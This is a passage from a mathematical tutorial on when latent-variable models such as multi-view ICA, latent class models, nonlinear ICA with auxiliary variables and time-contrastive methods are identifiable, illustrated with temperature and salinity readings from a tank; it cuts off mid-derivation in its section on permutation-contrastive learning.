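To remove the rotation, one has to assume more about the latents or the noise. Researchers in brain imaging developed models for this purpose, in which each view is a recording of a different person watching the same film:

xᵢ = Aᵢ(s + nᵢ)

Here s is the response that everyone shares, and nᵢ is person i's deviation from it. The noise is a corruption that acts on each latent separately, before the mixing. In the tank, it could be the difference between the temperature at one probe and the average temperature. *Modeling Shared Responses in Neuroimaging Studies through MultiView ICA* (Richard, Gresele and colleagues, 2020) assumes independent non-Gaussian latents and the same noise variance throughout, and proves that the matrices Aᵢ are identifiable up to order and scale, with the same reordering in every view.

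*Shared Independent Component Analysis for Multi-Subject Neuroimaging* (Richard, Ablin and colleagues, 2021) extends this to latents that may be Gaussian. The result requires at least three views, invertible Aᵢ, and independent latents with unit variance. The noise must be Gaussian and independent across latents, but its variance may differ across latents and views. The model is identifiable up to order and sign if every pair of Gaussian latents has different noise variances in at least one view.

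The proof starts with the argument above, which reduces the ambiguity to one rotation common to all views. This rotation must turn the independent components of s + nᵢ into other independent components. By the theorem behind linear ICA, it can mix only Gaussian latents with one another. If two Gaussian latents have noise variances of 0.1 and 0.4 in some view, rotating them by 45 degrees would give their noises a covariance of 0.15 in absolute value, but the model requires zero. One view with unequal variances is enough to exclude every rotation of this pair except those that swap the latents or flip their signs. If the variances are equal in every view, all rotations remain possible, so the condition is also necessary.

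This restriction on the noise helps even with two views. If latent j has noise variances v₁ and v₂ in the two views, its canonical correlation is 1/√((1 + v₁)(1 + v₂)). When these correlations all differ, ordinary CCA separates the latents, but it does not determine their scale or how the noise is divided between the views. Suppose instead that temperature has noise variances 0.1 and 0.4, and salinity has 0.4 and 0.1. Both canonical correlations are then 0.81, and if the latents are Gaussian, two views cannot separate them. A third probe with a noise variance of 0.2 for both makes the model identifiable, because the lists of noise variances across the three views, (0.1, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.2), differ.

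Even then, multiset CCA, a common extension of CCA to several views, fails. It separates latents by their eigenvalues, which are equal for two latents whose lists contain the same variances in a different order. When two eigenvalues are only close, a small error in the estimated covariances can still mix the latents completely. Richard and colleagues correct this by looking for one matrix that makes the covariance matrices of all views nearly diagonal. In their 2021 simulations with four latents and five views, this worked for Gaussian latents with varied noise levels. When half the latents were Gaussian and the other half were non-Gaussian with equal noise levels, only a maximum-likelihood method that used both noise differences and non-Gaussianity separated them reliably.

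They also predicted the brain recordings of people they left out when estimating the shared response. Across four data sets, the maximum-likelihood method had an R² of 0.12 to 0.20, compared with 0.11 to 0.19 for the 2020 method, and the confidence intervals overlapped. These scores are weak evidence about whether either method separated the latents, because if one averages the estimates from different people, a rotation common to all of them cancels out of the prediction.

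### Counting parameters for a hidden class

The latent variable can also be a class, such as whether a water sample is contaminated or clean. An analyst has many samples and a few tests that come out positive or negative, but no one knows which samples are contaminated or how accurate the tests are. The main assumption is conditional independence, which means that among contaminated samples, the result of one test carries no information about the others, and the same is true among clean samples.

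With m tests, the model has 1 + 2m parameters: the share q of contaminated samples and, for each test, the probability of a positive result in each class. The data are the frequencies of the 2^m patterns of results, which sum to one and so provide 2^m − 1 free numbers. The table compares these counts with those for two Gaussian latents in the 2021 model, with two readings per view.

| Views | Class model: parameters | Class model: free probabilities | Linear model: parameters | Linear model: variances and covariances |
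|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 18 | 21 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | 24 | 36 |

Two views leave both models two numbers short. In the linear model, these are the unknown scales of the two latents. In the class model, the shortage is more harmful, because very different accounts of the tests fit equally well:

| Contaminated samples | Test 1 positive: contaminated / clean | Test 2 positive: contaminated / clean |
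|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% |
| 50% | 95% / 5% | 70% / 30% |
| 36% | 90% / 27.5% | 90% / 27.5% |

In every row, each test is positive for half the samples and both are positive for 34 per cent. More samples would only make the estimates of these percentages more precise.

A third test resolves the question. Let dⱼ be the difference between test j's two probabilities of a positive result, cⱼₖ the covariance between tests j and k, and t the average product of all three tests' deviations from their means. Then

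cⱼₖ = q(1 − q)dⱼdₖ and t = q(1 − q)(1 − 2q)d₁d₂d₃

Dividing the square of t by the product of the covariances removes the unknown accuracies:

t²/(c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2q)²/[q(1 − q)]

This equation has two solutions, q and 1 − q. For either one, d₁² = c₁₂c₁₃/[c₂₃q(1 − q)], and the signs of the covariances and of t determine the rest. The two solutions describe the same model with the class labels swapped. The analyst cannot identify the contaminated class from unlabelled data alone, however much there is, but can do so by also knowing that a particular test is better than chance.

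The information that determines q can be slight. If a third test is as accurate as the other two, all three are positive for 26.0 per cent of samples under the first row of the table and 27.6 per cent under the last. With 100 samples, that percentage has a standard error of more than four percentage points.

### What Kruskal's theorem adds

A model with more parameters than free probabilities cannot be identifiable, but having enough free probabilities does not guarantee that it is. Some of the equations relating the parameters to the probabilities may be redundant, or the equations may have several solutions. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, cite an example from the statistician Leo Goodman with three classes and four binary views. It has 14 parameters and 15 free probabilities, but the distributions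 it can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values give the same distribution.

In the 1970s, Joseph Kruskal proved a sufficient condition that avoids this problem. For r classes and three views, let Mⱼ be the matrix whose rows are the distributions of view j in each class. Its Kruskal rank Iⱼ is the largest number such that every set of that many rows is linearly independent. If every class has positive probability and

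I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

then the parameters are unique up to the labels of the classes. With two classes, a test has Kruskal rank 2 if its results depend on the class and 1 if they do not. Three informative tests give 6, exactly the required number.

Two views are not enough, for the same reason as in CCA. Their joint probabilities form a matrix, M₁ᵀDM₂, where D is diagonal and contains the class probabilities. A matrix can usually be factored in many ways, because inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the factors leaves the product unchanged. Three views give a three-dimensional array, which has only one decomposition of this kind if Kruskal's condition holds.

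Allman and colleagues turn this into a result for any number of views by combining them into three composite ones. Two binary tests together, for example, act as one view with four possible outcomes. They show that r classes are generically identifiable from p binary views if

p ≥ 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1

where the brackets round up. "Generically" means for all parameter values except a set of measure zero. For three classes, the formula gives five views. Counting alone would have suggested four, which Goodman's example rules out. For 1,000 classes, 21 binary views are enough, although fewer might do.

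Three views suffice for any number of classes if, within each view, no class's distribution is a weighted combination (possibly with negative weights) of the others. A view would violate this condition if readings from moderately contaminated water were distributed exactly like an equal mixture of readings from clean and heavily contaminated water. For continuous measurements, Allman and colleagues prove the result without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions. They divide each measurement's range into intervals and apply Kruskal's theorem to the resulting discrete variables. A slightly stronger condition involves only the joint distributions of pairs of views, which are observable, so it can in principle be checked on data.

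### Cases that fail

Seven equations in seven unknowns are not enough to identify the model if the results of one of the three tests don't depend on the class. That test's covariances with the other tests are then zero, so the formulas above divide by zero and only two views are informative. A test whose results depend only weakly on the class still satisfies the theorem's conditions, but small errors in its covariances cause large errors in the estimates. The model also cannot be identified if two classes have the same distribution in every view, because shifting probability from one class to the other doesn't affect the data. All these results assume that the number of classes is known.

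Dependence between the tests is harder to notice. Suppose half the samples are contaminated and each test is positive for 80 per cent of contaminated samples and 20 per cent of clean ones, but tests 1 and 2 use the same faulty reagent and always agree. The formulas then give d₁ = d₂ = 1, so these two tests appear perfect. Test 3 appears worse than it is, with positive results for 68 per cent of contaminated samples and 32 per cent of clean ones. The fit is exact because the estimated class is the result of test 1. With three binary tests, there are no spare probabilities that could reveal the error. A fourth test adds six, and the analyst can then check whether c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄ = c₁₄c₂₃, as conditional independence requires.

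### Learning the parameters and classifying a sample

As with noisy linear mixing, knowing the parameters exactly does not determine the latent value of each sample. With three independent tests of the kind just described, a sample that tests positive three times is contaminated with probability 0.985. If it tests positive twice and negative once, the probability is 0.8. The best possible rule, following the majority, misclassifies 10.4 per cent of samples. Collecting more samples does not lower this error rate, but running more tests on each sample does. With 21 such tests, the majority is wrong for about one sample in a thousand.

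The same holds for Gaussian latents in the model of Richard and colleagues. Given readings from m views with noise variances v₁, …, vₘ, the remaining variance of a latent is

1/(1 + 1/v₁ + … + 1/vₘ)

With a noise variance of 0.5 in every view, this is 1/3 for one view, 1/7 for three and 1/21 for ten. Three views can be enough to identify the mixing matrices, but each additional probe still improves the estimate of today's temperature.

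## Auxiliary variables that change the distribution of each latent

We can also get more information about the tank without adding probes, by recording an auxiliary variable u, such as the hour, with each reading from a single pair of instruments. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019) proved that such a variable can make the latents identifiable up to a component-wise ambiguity, even if f can be any smooth invertible function. In his 2026 notes, Forré still considers this the main way to extend ICA to nonlinear mixing.

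### Independence at each value of u

The model keeps x = f(s) and assumes that the latents are independent given u:

log p(s | u) = q₁(s₁, u) + … + qₙ(sₙ, u)

Here qᵢ(sᵢ, u) is the log density of latent i when the auxiliary variable equals u. The mixing function f must be the same for every u. The auxiliary variable can be a time, a class label, the position of a patch in an image, the soundtrack accompanying a picture, or the stimulus in a brain imaging experiment.

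The latents do not have to be independent over the whole record. Suppose temperature and salinity are independent within each day or night period, each with a variance of 1, but both have a mean of 1 by day and −1 by night. Over equal numbers of day and night readings, their correlation is 0.5. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) studies a variant in which each latent has its own auxiliary variable and, given that variable, the other latents and their auxiliary variables do not help predict it.

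Observing u helps the analyst reject wrong encoders, such as the map that rotates each point by an angle of r². If the latents are independent standard Gaussians by day, the map's outputs are too, so daytime data alone can't rule it out. But if the temperature's variance rises to 4 at night, the outputs become dependent and the analyst can reject the map. The analyst can reject a wrong encoder unless its outputs are independent at every hour, and each hour with a new distribution makes this condition harder to meet.

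### Training a classifier on shuffled pairs

To learn the encoder, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner turn the problem into classification. The analyst makes a second data set by shuffling the hours, so that each reading comes with an hour drawn at random from the record. A classifier then learns to distinguish true pairs (x, u) from shuffled pairs (x, u*). It computes a score

r(x, u) = ψ₁(h₁(x), u) + … + ψₙ(hₙ(x), u)

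and estimates the probability that the pair is true as 1/(1 + e^(−r)). The functions hᵢ and ψᵢ are neural networks trained together. Each output hᵢ(x) can interact with the hour, but the outputs cannot interact with one another. After training, the analyst keeps h as the encoder and discards the rest.

Suppose a particular reading is three times as common at 3 a.m. as in the record as a whole. If the two data sets are equally large, there are three true pairs of this reading with 3 a.m. for every shuffled one. The best estimate is therefore a probability of 3/4, which corresponds to a score of log 3. In general, the best score is the log of a density ratio:

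r(x, u) = log [p(x, u) / (p(x) p(u))] = log p(x | u) − log p(x)

Let g be the inverse of f, and J its Jacobian matrix. The change-of-variables formula gives

log p(x | u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(gᵢ(x), u) + log |det J(x)|

log p(x) = log p(g(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where p(g(x)) is the density of the latents over the whole record. The determinant measures how much g stretches or compresses space near x. It does not depend on the hour, so it cancels:

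r(x, u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(gᵢ(x), u) − log p(g(x))

The analyst therefore does not have to compute a Jacobian. But the cancellation requires f to be fixed. If cold night air changed the conductivity meter's response, the determinant would depend on u and would not cancel.

Hyvärinen and colleagues assume that the classifier can represent this optimum. When h equals g, this requires log p(g(x)) to be a sum with one term per latent, which means that the latents are independent over the whole record. They are not independent in the day and night example. Adding an unrestricted function a(x) to the score removes this requirement, and the proof below still works because a(x) does not involve u.

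### The variability assumption

For a point y in the space of the latents, let w(y, u) list the slopes and curvatures of the log densities at that point:

w(y, u) = (∂q₁/∂y₁, …, ∂qₙ/∂yₙ, ∂²q₁/∂y₁², …, ∂²qₙ/∂yₙ²)

The variability assumption is that for every y there are 2n + 1 values of u, written u₀ to u₂ₙ, such that the 2n vectors w(y, uⱼ) − w(y, u₀) are linearly independent. The main theorem also assumes that the data follow the model with smooth qᵢ, that the classifier can represent its optimum, and that h is invertible, with both h and its inverse smooth. With infinite data, each output hᵢ(x) is then an invertible function of a different latent.

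The analyst needs five hours for the tank. In the table's example, the latents are Gaussian, and each hour after the first changes one mean or one variance.

| Hour | Temperature: mean, variance | Salinity: mean, variance | Difference in w from hour 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 0, 1/2 | 0, 1 | (−y₁, 0, −1, 0) |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
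| 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1/2 | (0, −y₂, 0, −1) |

The four vectors are linearly independent for all y₁ and y₂, so the assumption holds. Real hours would differ less neatly, but if the means and variances at five hours are drawn at random and independently, the vectors are still almost certain to be linearly independent. The table shows that the condition from Hyvärinen and colleagues can hold for Gaussians whose mean and variance both depend on u, although they remark that it excludes them. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* proves component-wise recovery for the same latents in a different way.

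Ten latents require 21 values, and a hundred require 201. If u is continuous, like clock time, derivatives with respect to u can replace the differences, and 2n values are enough. Latents that remain dependent given u require more. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds an entry to w for every pair of latents with a direct link between them, so ten latents with nine links would require 30 values. Even with the extra values, the paper's first theorem recovers only the group of latents relevant to predicting a label, up to an invertible map of the whole group.

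### Why five values of u are enough for two latents

Let y = h(x) be the encoder's outputs, and let v(y) be the true latents as functions of these outputs. At the optimum,

Σᵢ ψᵢ(yᵢ, u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(vᵢ(y), u) − log p(v(y))

The aim is to show that each vᵢ depends on only one output. As in the proof for linear ICA, the main step is to take a mixed second derivative, here with respect to y₁ and y₂. The left side vanishes, because each of its terms contains only one output. Write ∂ⱼ for the derivative with respect to yⱼ, and qᵢ′ and qᵢ″ for the derivatives of qᵢ with respect to its latent. The right side then gives

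q₁″(∂₁v₁)(∂₂v₁) + q₂″(∂₁v₂)(∂₂v₂) + q₁′∂₁∂₂v₁ + q₂′∂₁∂₂v₂ = c(y)

where c(y) is the mixed derivative of log p(v(y)). Only the qᵢ′ and qᵢ″ depend on u.

For a fixed y, there are five unknowns: the two products of first derivatives, the two mixed derivatives of v, and c(y). Each value of u gives one linear equation in them. Subtracting the equation for u₀ from the other four eliminates c(y) and leaves four equations in four unknowns. The coefficients of these equations are the entries of the difference vectors. These vectors are linearly independent by the variability assumption, so all four unknowns are zero.

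In particular, (∂₁v₁)(∂₂v₁) = 0, so at this point the temperature responds to at most one of the outputs. The same is true of the salinity, and the two cannot respond to the same output because v is invertible. The temperature also cannot follow output 1 in one region and output 2 in another. The derivatives are continuous, so both would be zero at the border between the regions, and v would not be smoothly invertible there. So each latent is an invertible function of one output everywhere.

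With n latents, each pair of outputs gives an equation with 2n + 1 unknowns, and the same 2n + 1 values of u work for all pairs. The result does not depend on using a classifier. The argument also applies to any two models of this kind that have the same distribution of readings at every u, because subtracting the equation for u₀ removes their Jacobian terms too.

### Latents that change in only one way

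The variability assumption fails for some very common distributions. A latent is conditionally exponential of order k if its density has the form

p(sᵢ | u) = [Qᵢ(sᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] exp[Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(sᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)], with j running from 1 to k

The functions Tᵢⱼ are fixed, and u affects the latent only through the k numbers λᵢⱼ. A Gaussian whose mean and variance both change has order 2, with sᵢ and sᵢ² as its two functions. If all the latents have order 1, the variability assumption cannot hold.

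Suppose, for example, that temperature and salinity are Gaussian with mean zero at every hour, and only their variances σ₁² and σ₂² depend on u. Then

w(s, u) = −(1/σ₁²)(s₁, 0, 1, 0) − (1/σ₂²)(0, s₂, 0, 1)

Every difference vector is a linear combination of the same two vectors, so the difference vectors span at most two of the four dimensions, however many hours the record covers. The four equations in the proof therefore no longer force the unknowns to be zero.

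Hyvärinen and colleagues prove a separate theorem for conditionally exponential latents. The theorem requires nk + 1 values of u for which the nk vectors of changes in the λᵢⱼ are linearly independent. The classifier then recovers the functions Tᵢⱼ(sᵢ) up to an affine map. For the tank, three suitable hours are enough to recover s₁² and s₂² up to an affine map.

One example in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* has variances of u and u². At u = 1, 2 and 3, the two variances are (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The trained classifier supplies the log density of a reading at each hour relative to the first:

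log p(x | u = 2) − log p(x | u = 1) = s₁²/4 + 3s₂²/8 − 1.04

log p(x | u = 3) − log p(x | u = 1) = s₁²/3 + 4s₂²/9 − 1.65

The analyst does not know the variances, so these equations give her two different mixtures of the squares with unknown coefficients. If she knew the variances, she could solve the equations for the two squares.

The solution is also sensitive to error. Even with known variances, an error of 0.01 in the first log ratio changes the estimate of s₁² by 0.32. If only the temperature's variance had risen to 4 in one hour, and only the salinity's in another, the same error would change the estimate by 0.027. Both sets of hours satisfy the theorem's conditions, but the theorem assumes infinite data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the 2019 theory gives no guidance on how many samples are enough.

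The analyst can remove the remaining linear mixture with linear ICA. If both variances rise and fall together, the squares are dependent over the whole record but independent within any single hour, so she can apply linear ICA to the data from one hour. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* shows that for non-monotonic functions such as squares, fitting the full model removes the mixture without this extra step.

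Neither method works if the latents are Gaussian and u changes only their means. With unit variances, the latents and their means can be rotated together without changing the distribution of the observations, as in Gaussian factor analysis. A thousand hours of data would therefore determine the rotation no better than three. The table compares these cases.

| How u changes the latents | Order | Values of u | Guaranteed recovery |
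|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, means only | 1 | n + 1 | The latents up to an affine map |
| Gaussian with mean zero, variances only | 1 | n + 1 | Their squares up to an affine map |
| Gaussian, means and variances | 2 | 2n + 1 | Each latent up to an invertible function |
| Any other smooth density that meets the variability assumption | Not 1 | 2n + 1 | Each latent up to an invertible function |

### Class labels

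A class label can serve as u if the aim is to understand the data rather than predict the class. In an experiment, for example, the label might be the treatment each subject received, which the researcher already knows. The number of classes limits how many latents the theorem covers. Under the variability assumption, ten classes are enough for four latents, and 1,000 are enough for 499. The latents must also be independent within each class. In a set of animal photographs labelled by species, size and colour may be related across species but must be independent among the horses.

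An ordinary image classifier uses no shuffled pairs. It learns to predict the class from x by minimising cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that it gives to the correct class. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that this can also recover latents. They assume that the latents form a vector s of length 1 and that each class c is a cluster around a direction v_c:

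p(s | c) ∝ exp(κ v_c · s)

A single number κ determines how tight all the clusters are. If the classes are equally common, the true log odds between classes a and b are κ(v_a − v_b) · s. The classifier's log odds are (w_a − w_b) · h(x), where w_a and w_b are the weights of its last layer. At the optimum, the two agree for every pair of classes. If the class vectors v_a point in enough different directions, one can solve these equations for s as a linear function of h(x).

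This resembles the case in which only the means change, because the classes differ only in the direction of their clusters, and the ambiguity is again linear. But the result is not a special case of the earlier theorems, because the coordinates of a vector of length 1 cannot be independent. Knowing all but one determines the absolute value of the last.

Reizinger and colleagues (2024) found that classifiers recovered the latents up to a linear map in simulations and on a standard disentanglement benchmark. They could also linearly decode proxies for the underlying factors from networks trained on ImageNet photographs. The ImageNet result is weaker evidence for the theorem, because no one knows the photographs' true latents or whether the classes form clusters of the assumed shape.

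### When an auxiliary variable does not help

Observing many values of u does not help identify the latents if they all respond to u in the same way. Suppose y₁ and y₂ are independent latents that have exponential distributions with the same mean m(u), where u is the hour. Their sum y₁ + y₂ and the share y₁/(y₁ + y₂) are also independent at every hour, and the share is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever m(u) is. The readings can therefore be described using y₁ and y₂, which both change with the hour, or using the sum and the share, of which only the sum changes. Both descriptions satisfy the conditional independence model, so data from any number of hours cannot distinguish them. They are still different descriptions, because the states (1, 3) and (3, 1) differ in both y₁ and y₂ but have the same sum.

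If u has no effect on two or more latents, it does not help separate them from one another. The percentile-and-rotation maps of Gresele and colleagues can mix these latents without changing their distribution at any value of u.

A label with too few values can also leave the latents undetermined, even if it affects both. Suppose the only label is day or night, and temperature and salinity are Gaussian with fixed means and larger variances at night. The ratio of the night density to the day density is then constant along closed loops around the mean. Every state can be moved along its loop at a speed that leaves the day density unchanged. This also leaves the night density unchanged, because it equals the day density times a ratio that is constant on each loop. The movement mixes temperature and salinity, but the resulting model fits both periods exactly. A third label value adds another density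 ratio that the movement would have to preserve, and this ratio is usually constant along different loops.

The auxiliary variable u must contain information that the readings do not, so it cannot be computed from them. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain why with the example x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and u = x₁. Once u is known, s₁ equals u − s₂, so the latents are completely dependent. A coarser label has the same problem. If s₁ and s₂ are independent standard Gaussians and u records only whether x₁ is above or below its mean, their correlation is −0.47 in each half of the data. Labels made by clustering the readings also have this problem. If labels computed from the readings satisfied the assumptions, one could always create them and identify the latents from the readings alone, which would contradict Darmois's result.

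When labels are too easy to predict, a classifier can be nearly perfect without learning the exact log ratio that the proof requires. For example, if the correct score is 12, a score of 10 already gives a probability of 0.99995. Raising the score to 12 increases the probability only to 0.999994, so the loss hardly changes. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* reports a simulation of this problem with time-contrastive learning, a related method in which a classifier predicts which segment of a time series each sample came from. The mean of one observed variable differed so much across segments that this variable alone was enough to identify the segment. The classifier was highly accurate, but its features did not recover the latents.

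### The 2019 simulations

Hyvärinen and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with five latents and 65,536 points. In the first experiment, the points lay on a two-dimensional grid, and u was each point's position. Each latent was a Laplace variable (more sharply peaked and heavier-tailed than a Gaussian) multiplied by a scale that varied across the grid. A random three-layer neural network mixed the latents. After training, they applied linear ICA to the encoder's outputs and measured the correlation with the true latents. The results were similar to those of time-contrastive learning.

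They intended this experiment as a test of the main theorem, on latents that are not conditionally exponential. But a Laplace variable with scale σ(u) has the log density −√2|s|/σ(u) plus a term that depends only on u, so it is conditionally exponential of order 1 and the variability assumption fails. The encoder also ended in absolute values and did not have to be invertible, contrary to the theorem's assumptions. The experiment's success is therefore better evidence for the theorem on conditionally exponential latents, which also explains why the final step of linear ICA was appropriate.

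The second experiment, designed for that theorem, used time series cut into 10, 50, 100 or 300 segments, with the segment number as u. It scored only the absolute values of the latents because their signs remained undetermined. The new method again did about as well as time-contrastive learning. Neither experiment tested how well the method works when the latents are dependent given u. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* reports that a generative model recovered the latents slightly better than time-contrastive learning did in later simulations on similar data.

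### Checking the assumptions without the latents

The assumptions are about unobserved latents, but they have some consequences for the readings. For example, if the classifier does no better than chance, there is no sign that the hour affects any latent. Good accuracy doesn't show that the hour affects every latent, because a change in one is enough to produce it.

The conditionally exponential model makes a more specific prediction if temperature and salinity are Gaussian with mean zero at every hour. Comparing the density of x at each of the other 23 hours with its density at the first gives 23 log ratios, which must all be linear combinations of the same two functions of x and a constant. If fitting these ratios clearly requires a third function, the model is wrong.

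The analyst can also test whether the encoder's outputs are independent within each hour, preferably on readings not used for training. Dependence would mean that training failed or the model is wrong. Independence at a single hour would be weak evidence, since Darmois's recipe can always achieve it, but one fixed encoder can rarely achieve it at many different hours by chance.

An analyst can check the variability assumption on the estimated latents, because the proof still holds when the true and estimated latents swap roles. If the estimated model fits exactly and its log densities satisfy the assumption, any other description with latents that are independent at each hour must agree with it up to a component-wise ambiguity. With finite data, noise will almost always make the estimated difference vectors linearly independent, so the analyst should check their singular values and treat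 very small ones as a warning.

None of these checks can show that the outputs are temperature and salinity. Suppose evaporation makes the tank saltier on hot days, so that at any given hour the salinity equals half the temperature plus an independent quantity e. Temperature and salinity are then dependent given u, but temperature and e are independent. If the distributions of temperature and e vary enough from hour to hour, the encoder recovers those two quantities, fits the readings exactly and passes every check. An analyst would need a few samples of known salinity, or some knowledge of evaporation, to discover that the second output is e rather than salinity.

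## Time structure as the source of extra information

If the analyst keeps the tank's readings in order, she has an auxiliary variable without recording anything else. She can use either a reading's position in the series or the previous reading as u. The position can help when the distribution changes over time, and the previous reading can help when successive values depend on one another. A series may have either property without the other.

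Suppose the temperature, measured from its average, is drawn independently every minute, with a variance of 1 by day and 4 by night. This series is nonstationary because its distribution changes, but the last value doesn't help predict the next for someone who knows the hour. Suppose instead that each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus independent noise with a variance of 0.19. The variance is then 0.81 + 0.19 = 1 at every minute, so the distribution never changes and the series is stationary, but it has memory because successive values have a correlation of 0.9.

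### Time-contrastive learning

In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) use changes in the data's distribution over time as the extra information. They cut the series into segments, usually of equal length, and train a neural network to predict which segment a single reading came from. The network's last layer is linear in a set of features h(x). After training, they discard that layer and apply linear ICA to the features.

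The theorem is an early version of the one for conditionally exponential latents, with the segment τ in place of the hour. In its simplest form, the latents have order 1 and share one function q:

log p_τ(sᵢ) = λᵢ(τ) q(sᵢ) − log Zᵢ(τ)

Here Zᵢ(τ) normalises the density. If q(s) = −s²/2, for example, the latent is Gaussian and λᵢ(τ) is one over its variance. With infinite data and equal segments, the network's score for segment τ, relative to segment 1, is

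w_τ · h(x) + b_τ = Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(sᵢ) + constant

where w_τ and b_τ are the weights of the last layer. Each segment supplies one linear equation of this kind. Let L be the matrix of the differences λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1), with a row for each segment and a column for each latent. If the rank of L equals the number of latents, one can solve the equations for q(s₁), …, q(sₙ) as affine functions of the features.

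Suppose the temperature has inverse variances of 1, 2 and 4 in three segments, and the salinity has 1, 3 and 2. Subtracting the first segment's values from those of the second and third gives L the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), so its rank is 2. If the salinity's inverse variance were always twice the temperature's, the rows would be (1, 2) and (3, 6), and the rank would be 1. The network could then learn only the sum q(s₁) + 2q(s₂), however many segments the record contained.

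Linear ICA removes the remaining linear mixture. It needs non-Gaussian inputs, and the q(sᵢ) are always non-Gaussian because q must have an upper limit for the density to integrate to one. Usually only the sign of each latent remains unknown, since q is typically an even function such as the square or the absolute value. In principle, even the signs are recoverable. The readings at which the estimated square of the temperature is zero form a curve, with warmer-than-average water on one side and colder water on the other. The analyst can give the two sides opposite signs without knowing which is warm. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that this recovers each latent up to a monotonic function, but they warn that it may be very hard to do in practice.

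The 2016 simulations of time-contrastive learning used a random neural network to mix 20 Laplace latents whose scales varied between segments of 512 points. Time-contrastive learning recovered the latents' absolute values reasonably well under nonlinear mixing, whereas linear ICA, a kernel method and an autoencoder failed. Adding segments improved recovery, even though the classifier became less accurate at identifying which segment a point came from because some segments inevitably had similar distributions.

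Hyvärinen and Morioka also applied the method to magnetoencephalography (MEG), recordings of brain activity from 306 sensors around the head. The network learned ten features from recordings of nine volunteers at rest, divided into 12.5-second segments. In separate sessions, a linear classifier used these features to tell whether a volunteer was hearing, seeing or feeling a stimulus, or resting. It was more accurate with these features than with features from the other methods, and networks with three or more layers did better than a single layer.

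This is evidence that the features carry information about brain activity, but not that each one is a separate latent. Hyvärinen and Morioka point out that replacing the final ICA step with whitening would not change the classifier's accuracy, because the two differ only by a rotation. The experiment also shows a problem that can arise when f varies slightly across the data. A single classifier trained to identify segments from all volunteers and sessions mainly learned recording artefacts that differed between sessions, so Hyvärinen and Morioka gave each session its own last layer.

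### Slow feature analysis

A stationary series gives time-contrastive learning nothing to work with, but its memory can still help. *An Extension of Slow Feature Analysis for Nonlinear Blind Source Separation* by Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott (2014) looks for functions of the readings that vary as slowly as possible. For a signal y(t) = g(x(t)) with mean zero and unit variance, the quantity to minimise is

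Δ(y) = average over time of (dy/dt)²

The function g may use only the current reading, so it cannot make its output slow by averaging over time.

If g can be any function, the mixing function does not affect the result. Every function of the readings is also a function of the latents, and vice versa, so the slowest signal is the same one the analyst would find by observing the latents directly. Distorting a signal tends to speed it up, as when squaring a sine wave doubles its frequency. Sprekeler and colleagues prove that the slowest non-constant function of any one latent is monotonic in it, and that the slowest function of all the readings depends only on the slowest latent.

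The next slowest signal need not be another latent. For Gaussian latents whose statistics look the same forwards and backwards in time, the relevant functions are polynomials. A polynomial of degree k in a latent with speed Δ has speed kΔ, and the speeds of different latents add when one multiplies their polynomials. If the temperature has a speed of 1 and the salinity 2.5, the signals in order are:

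| Signal | Speed |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 |
| Quadratic function of temperature | 2 |
| Salinity | 2.5 |
| Cubic function of temperature | 3 |
| Temperature times salinity | 3.5 |

The algorithm therefore takes the slowest signal as its estimate of the temperature, removes everything that correlates with any polynomial of that estimate up to a chosen degree, and searches again. The slowest remaining signal is the salinity.

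This fails if the latents are equally slow. Rotating two unit-variance latents through an angle θ gives a signal with speed Δ₁cos²θ + Δ₂sin²θ, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the speeds of the latents. When Δ₁ = Δ₂, every rotation has the same speed, so speed cannot identify the latents. If the speeds differ only slightly, the latents can be separated with enough data. Sprekeler and colleagues roughly estimate that a 5 per cent difference requires about 400 independent stretches of the series, or 4,000 samples if the series stays correlated for ten samples.

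In their 2014 tests, Sprekeler and colleagues mixed pairs of music excerpts with a spiral-shaped function. Given enough data, the algorithm recovered both excerpts with a correlation above 0.9 for more than 90 per cent of the pairs. With longer excerpts from string quartets by Bartók, it tended either to do very well or to fail completely, which they attribute to the quartets' similar long-run statistics. Short excerpts were easier to tell apart because the music differed from moment to moment. In a test with six artificial latents, the algorithm recovered only four with a correlation above 0.9, even after 100,000 samples, probably because errors in the early estimates accumulate in the later ones.

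### Permutation-contrastive learning

Two latents with identical statistics can still be separable if one looks at more than their speeds. In 2017, Hyvärinen and Morioka published permutation-contrastive learning, in which a classifier learns to tell true successive pairs (xₜ, xₜ₋₁) from pairs whose second reading comes from a random point in the series. This is the classifier for shuffled hours with the previous reading in place of the hour. The same encoder processes both readings, and at the optimum the score is

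r(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) = Σᵢ log [p(sᵢ,ₜ, sᵢ,ₜ₋₁) / (p(sᵢ,ₜ) p(sᵢ,ₜ₋₁))]

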